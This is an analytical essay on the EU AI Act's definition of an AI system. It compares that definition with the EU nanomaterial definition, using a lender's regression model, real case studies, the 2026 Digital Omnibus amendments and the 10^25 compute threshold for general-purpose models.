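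Researchers disagree about what the sentence means. Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* (2025), treat regression as a form of optimisation and find the exclusion clear. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude only software that speeds up regressions, not the regressions themselves. Her reading fits the examples better, because the weather and satellite components both assist a larger calculation. It also avoids a contradiction, since the Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, and a regression learns its weights. Long use is a poor test in any case, because banks have used neural networks against card fraud since the early 1990s, and the Commission gives fraud detection trained on past transactions as an example of AI.

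So the regression tool is probably an AI system. But a lender who takes the sentence literally could argue that it isn't, as interest groups already have. Villalobos-Quesada cites one of them, ACCIS, an association of credit-data companies, which disputes that logistic regression is AI under the Act.

The exclusion of simple prediction is also hard to apply. It covers all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", but the Commission neither defines "basic" nor sets a level of performance. Its examples do little more than take averages. If regression counts as basic and predicts defaults as well as a neural network does, a literal reading would exclude the neural network too, which the Commission can hardly have intended.

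With the numbers used here, the officer's table and the regression also lead to the same decisions for whole years and whole tenths of income, because each point in the table equals a tenth of a unit of *z* and the 20 % limit falls between 16 and 17 points. A lender could convert the regression into the points table and run the same code as for the officer's table. If the building phase counts, the converted table is still an AI system and the officer's is not. An inspector could not tell them apart from the software and would need the records of how each was made. The distinction makes some sense, because weights learned from past loans can reproduce past discrimination without anyone noticing, although an officer's judgement can too.

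### What happened with real systems

SPIDeRR, the tool that Villalobos-Quesada tested, has the same structure as the lender's regression. It estimates the probability of several rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire about symptoms. Researchers chose the variables, a program fitted the weights, and the weights stay fixed in use. Villalobos-Quesada turned the seven elements of the definition into questions, answered them for SPIDeRR and could not firmly conclude whether it is an AI system. The tool inferred during development, but in use it only carries out a calculation that a person could do by hand, and she found no guidance on how to weigh the two phases.

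She also doubts that SPIDeRR is autonomous enough, since it does nothing until a patient or doctor asks it to. The guidelines are clearer on this point than she suggests, because they accept software that depends on typed input, but her doubts about inference are better founded.

Rossi and colleagues, a team of lawyers and bioengineers in Pisa, examined a robotic knee and a robotic ankle, each with three layers of control. The lowest layer adjusts the motor current by a fixed formula. The middle layer calculates the required force with a model trained on data from healthy people. At the top layer, a human operator currently selects the activity, such as climbing stairs. The degree of autonomy therefore differs between layers of the same product.

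The team also found that lawyers and engineers used the same words differently. Engineers would call a prosthetic knee adaptive if it switches settings on the stairs, even if it learns nothing, whereas the Act's preamble equates adaptiveness with self-learning. This difference has no legal effect because the definition doesn't require adaptiveness. The difference over inference is more serious. In the engineers' sense, nearly all control algorithms infer something, so the inference requirement, which is meant to narrow the definition, could cover almost any machine with a controller. Rossi and colleagues also noticed that the Commission's exclusion of basic data processing is circular, because it describes such processing as working "without using AI techniques", but they thought the Commission's examples were clear enough to use.

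### Too narrow or too broad

In 2022, when the Council was working on a narrower text, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, warned in *Wired* that a narrow definition would give companies a reason to escape the Act by presenting their products as something other than AI. The lender could replace its neural network with the officer's table and go on refusing people with no duties under the Act.

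One reply is that the table, unlike the network, can be inspected, so the lender would have given up the feature that caused most concern. Lenders also remain subject to existing legislation, which, as DLA Piper points out, already regulates credit models strictly. This answers Bryson if the table really is written by hand, but not if a company keeps its trained model and relies on the vague exclusion for regression, which is an easier way to evade the rules.

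Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues instead that the definition is too broad. For example, it covers expert systems, even though people wrote their rules and can usually trace how they reached a conclusion. For a listed use, an expert system is subject to the same requirements as an opaque neural network.

The breadth of the definition still generally matters little for a spam filter or a film recommender, because the Act's heavy duties fall on few uses. This is the usual defence of a broad definition. The European Commission maintains that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. That was an overstatement when it was written, because Article 4 then required every provider and deployer of an AI system to ensure that staff understood AI. The defence does not help the lender, whose use is on the list of those with heavy duties, so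 the definition alone determines whether the lender faces the full set of duties or none.

Uncertainty about the definition can lead organisations to interpret it too cautiously. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has seen this in practice, and that a Dutch NGO advised organisations to "err on the side of caution". Hospitals and universities may then spend money on compliance for simple statistical tools that legislators never had in mind. A commercial lender has more reason to read the definition narrowly, so similar software could fall under different rules depending on who owns it.

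### The definition in late 2026

Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not use the chance to clarify its definition of an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has amended the Act since July, changes the list of definitions only by narrowing the meaning of "safety component" and adding two entries on company size. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, is unchanged. The Omnibus also softened Article 4, so that companies must now only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and postponed the duties for credit scoring and similar high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

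The Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines on the definition either. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, repeat that software must meet the definition in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk, and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for the definition's meaning.

The Court of Justice had apparently not interpreted Article 3(1) by early December 2026, though Bulgarian judges have given it opportunities to do so. In November 2024 a court in Sofia sent it 17 questions from a telecoms company's lawsuit against a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the automatic calculation of his fees fell under the AI Act's right to an explanation, as Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) reports. The Court rejected a second request in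 the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible for lack of information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2026).

MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a later and more relevant reference to the Court, about software that simulates a road accident from data entered by an expert. The Bulgarian judges ask whether the software is a "high-risk AI system", and the Court may first have to decide whether it is an AI system.

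## Deciding which lessons carry over from nanomaterials to AI

The EU uses its definitions of "nanomaterial" and "AI system" to select products for special rules before anyone has judged whether a particular product is dangerous, but the two definitions differ in most other respects.

| | Nanomaterial (2022 Recommendation) | AI system (AI Act, Article 3(1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining property | size of the constituent particles | inference, with some autonomy |
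| Numerical line | at least 50 % of particles, by number, from 1 to 100 nm; materials below 6 m²/cm³ are out | none |
| Link to risk | none; the laws that use the term set the duties | none; the Act's lists of uses set most duties |
| Legal force | binds nobody until a law adopts the wording | binding since February 2025 |
| Guidance | JRC instructions for measurement | Commission guidelines with examples |
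| Means of revision | the Commission can issue a new text alone, but each law that copied the old one needs its own update | Parliament and Council must amend the Act; the Commission can rewrite its guidelines and the Court can interpret the text |
| Who must prove what | the company classifies its material, and needs a low surface area or microscope images to show that it is not a nanomaterial | the provider classifies its own software, with no prescribed test either way |

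The main published comparisons of nanotechnology and AI are about governing the two fields, not defining them in law, so the three lessons tested below are inferences from the two legal texts and their histories. Andrew Maynard opposed a definition of nanomaterials in 2011. In 2023, he and Sean Dudley wrote in *Nature Nanotechnology* that people working on AI could learn from nanotechnology, for instance from its early efforts to bring researchers, companies and the public together.

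A 2025 case study for Microsoft by the materials scientist Jennifer Dionne, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, also looks for lessons for AI regulation. It describes the nanoscale as anything below 1,000 nm, ten times the EU's limit, so experts still define even the basic term differently. Microsoft's own report of the same title draws on her study and one on genome editing. It concludes that risk thresholds are hard to set in the abstract, because risks become easier to assess once a technology is applied to a particular use. Microsoft has a commercial interest in how the EU regulates AI, but the nanomaterial case supports this conclusion, since nobody found a scientific basis for either 100 nm or 50 %.

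### A number moves disputes to measurement

Some NGOs still thought the 50 % threshold was too high in 2021, but much of the practical difficulty was with measurement. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025), in *25 years of research and regulation*, show that the same material can count as a nanomaterial or not, depending on whether the analyst records each particle's smallest width, its largest width or the diameter of a circle with the same area.

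Disputes like this can shrink over time. The EU definition specifies that the smallest dimension counts, and the OECD published test guidelines for surface area by volume in 2022 and for particle size in 2023. Two laboratories that disagree can swap samples and look for the cause. They may still differ, but mainly on powders close to the limit.

The lender and an inspector could agree on the code, the data and every weight of the lender's logistic regression and still disagree about whether it "infers". There is no agreed way to measure inference, so only a court ruling or a clearer legal text would settle the disagreement.

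Legislators could set a numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of values that a program has fitted to data, but this could exclude programs that have the same effects as those it covers. A limit of 100 would separate the lender's regression, which has four fitted values, from its neural network, which has perhaps thousands. Yet the regression can refuse the same applicants and reproduce the same bias from past loans. Expert systems, which may contain no fitted values, would also fall outside the law. To avoid the law, a company could train a large network and then fit a short formula to imitate it.

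Particle size is also an imperfect guide to hazard, but it is a physical property that contributes to the effects regulators worry about, and a manufacturer cannot change it without changing the product. The lesson therefore explains why the two definitions cause different kinds of dispute, but it does not justify adding a number to Article 3(1).

### Leaving hazard to other rules

The case for a definition that ignores hazard depends on what happens after classification. Maynard complained that any definition would include many harmless materials, but that matters much less if defining is only the first step. In *The Case for an Information-Forcing Regulatory Definition of “Nanomaterials”* (2013), David Dana, a law professor at Northwestern University in the US, answers Maynard by imagining an agency that defines 10,000 materials as nanomaterials, decides that 1,000 of them need testing,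 and ends up requiring labels or warnings for only a handful.

The AI Act's second step is different. Its high-risk category covers AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, and AI for listed uses in sensitive areas such as credit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that legislators and the Commission drew up these categories from an abstract assessment of risk. Neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI specifies in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable.

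For a nanomaterial, the second step produces evidence about that material, which can raise or lower concern, but for software it mostly means checking whether the use is on a list. The lender's neural network is therefore high-risk before anyone has tested it, and a tool for an unlisted use is not high-risk even if it performs badly.

A list is at least easier to adjust than a definition. For example, the Council of the EU's text of the 2026 amendment empowers the Commission to limit the Act's requirements for some products where other EU law protects people equally well. Adding this power did not require changing the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).

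This lesson carries over fairly well, but the second step can sort only what the definition covers. If the regression falls outside Article 3(1), the list of high-risk uses doesn't apply to it, just as the second step for nanomaterials doesn't apply to a powder slightly below the 50 % threshold.

### The cost of an open review

The food and cosmetics sectors waited for the Commission's review before aligning their definitions. This supports the lesson that an open review delays adoption, though both sectors already had their own definitions and might have moved slowly anyway. Other legislators put the 2011 wording into REACH and the medical devices law during the review, which left both laws with outdated wording. An open review can thereforeLead to inconsistent definitions as well as delay.

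Article 3(1) can take effect without being adopted in any further EU law, so the delay seen with nanomaterials cannot recur inside the AI Act. Reviewing the definition could still lead companies to put off preparing for the high-risk duties, or lead foreign legislators to hold back their own laws. But leaving it unchanged would not resolve the doubts about whether it covers regression.

Dana proposes that agencies review their definitions at least every five years and explain in public why they have or have not changed them. He would also let anyone petition at any time to have a material included or excluded. A fixed timetable would help companies plan, but the Commission also had a deadline and missed it by years. Ideally, Dana would write the commitment into a regulation, which would make a missed deadline harder to ignore.

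### The 10²⁵ threshold for AI models

The AI Act does set numerical thresholds for computing power in its separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Act began with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems, and legislators added the thresholds after models such as the one behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls this a significant shift in approach.

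Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). These capabilities are the main ground for classifying a model as having systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

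An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) deals with the calculation. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

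A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and average 40% of that, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and cross the threshold after 29 days.

As with nanomaterials, the computing threshold raises questions about measurement, including what to count and who counts it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller model made by compressing a larger one inherits the larger one's computing total. An inspector can buy a powder and examine it under a microscope, but cannot tell from a finished model how much computing went into it. The system therefore relies on figures that companies report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks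 of reaching the threshold, or of expecting to, and must include their estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The threshold is less rigid than the 50 % rule. A provider above it can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Designation does roughly what the deleted flexibility clause could have done for nanomaterials, but for one model at a time. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training ESM3 took 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper describes it as among the most advanced models of its kind.

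The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its consultation draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Here too, judgement can override the number. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the guidelines in which a model above 10²³ is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

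ESM3 may be a special case, but there are general ways to build a powerful model below 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing when the model answers questions. Computing used to answer questions does not count toward the Act's threshold.

The significance of 10²⁵ training operations changes as developers spend more and learn to train more efficiently, whereas a 100 nm particle is the same in 2026 as in 2011. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a model with it would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most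 advanced models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. As the most advanced models improve, the threshold therefore covers more and more models that are well behind them. Raising it would exclude some of these weaker models, but would also let more of the capable, efficiently trained models escape the presumption.

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. One proposal is to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. A study for the JRC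 by Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), also proposed regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September and appears not to have changed by early December. It now has real consequences, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 % of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

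The best defence of the compute threshold resembles Hermann Stamm's defence of particle size. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats training compute as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a measure of how harmful a model is. It adds that the filter needs an updating mechanism. The Act provides a legal power to update the threshold but sets no timetable, so the lesson about open reviews applies more directly here than to Article 3(1). A provider planning to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations cannot know whether the presumption will still cover it.

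### Schuett's alternative: scope by source of risk

Some of these difficulties might disappear if the law did not try to define AI at all. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later updated to cover the Commission's 2021 proposal), Schuett argues that no existing definition of AI meets the requirements for a good legal definition. Most include harmless systems, such as game-playing programs, and some exclude dangerous ones. For example, if AI means software that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians may not qualify. Definitions that refer to "intelligence" replace one vague word with another.

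Jonas Schuett proposes that legislators instead name the sources of risk: how developers made a system, what people use it for and what it can do. A law could combine these. In his example, it would apply to facial recognition that is used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

For the lender, this works better than Article 3(1) because nobody would have to interpret "infer". A law on "credit scoring based on supervised learning" would clearly cover both the neural network and the regression, since both learn from loans labelled as repaid or not, and it would exclude the officer's table.

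Schuett answers the objection that courts handle vague terms all the time. He thinks "AI" is unusually vague, and that leaving its definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Other objections are harder to answer. Schuett himself thinks that a definition based only on techniques, or only on capabilities, covers some systems it shouldn't and misses some it should. Combining the two excludes harmless systems, but every added condition can also exclude harmful ones. A lender could avoid the law by switching from supervised learning to a technique the law does not name. Schuett also concedes that nobody knows whether today's techniques will last.

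He also suggests treating a "simple statistical approach" more lightly than supervised learning, but logistic regression is both, so the dispute over regression would become a dispute over which category it belongs in. General-purpose models pose another difficulty because they have no single use to list. Schuett expected that rules for very general AI would have to rely more on capabilities. The systemic-risk provisions are an attempt to do this, with computing power as a proxy for capabilities.

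### Dana's alternative: making companies disclose what they know

Dana keeps the definition but changes its purpose. It should be "information-forcing", which means it should make companies reveal what they know and reward them for finding out more. Regulators in 2013 knew too little about nanomaterials to describe the risky ones, and companies had little reason to help. Research costs money that competitors can save, and a company that discovers a hazard may face lawsuits or new rules. A voluntary reporting programme at the US EPA had produced little.

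Dana's approach first uses size to decide what is covered, because an objective test leaves companies less room to claim that their product does not count. A company can then have its material excluded by showing that the material will not be used where its size could cause harm, and that it has no novel properties that could harm people or the environment. Considering hazard only at this later stage avoids the circularity that led the Commission to leave hazard out.

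The exclusion is the weak part. It is hard to prove that a material has no harmful novel properties, and large companies can afford to try more easily than small ones. If the duties attached to the definition are light, few companies will bother to seek the exclusion. A material's use can also change. Dana himself warns, when discussing definitions based on exposure, that a material made for one purpose can end up being used for another or leak into drinking water after disposal. The information companies provide may not be widely shared either, since up to 90% of their notices to the EPA about new chemicals contained confidentiality claims.

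The EU already has something similar for large AI models. Computing power is a fairly objective first test, and a provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to supply evidence about its model. But companies still make many of the important decisions privately. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

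Dana's approach is harder to apply to AI systems, because Article 3(1) contains no objective first test. A lender that concludes its regression does not "infer" has no duty under the Act to tell anyone, and a regulator may never learn that the question arose.
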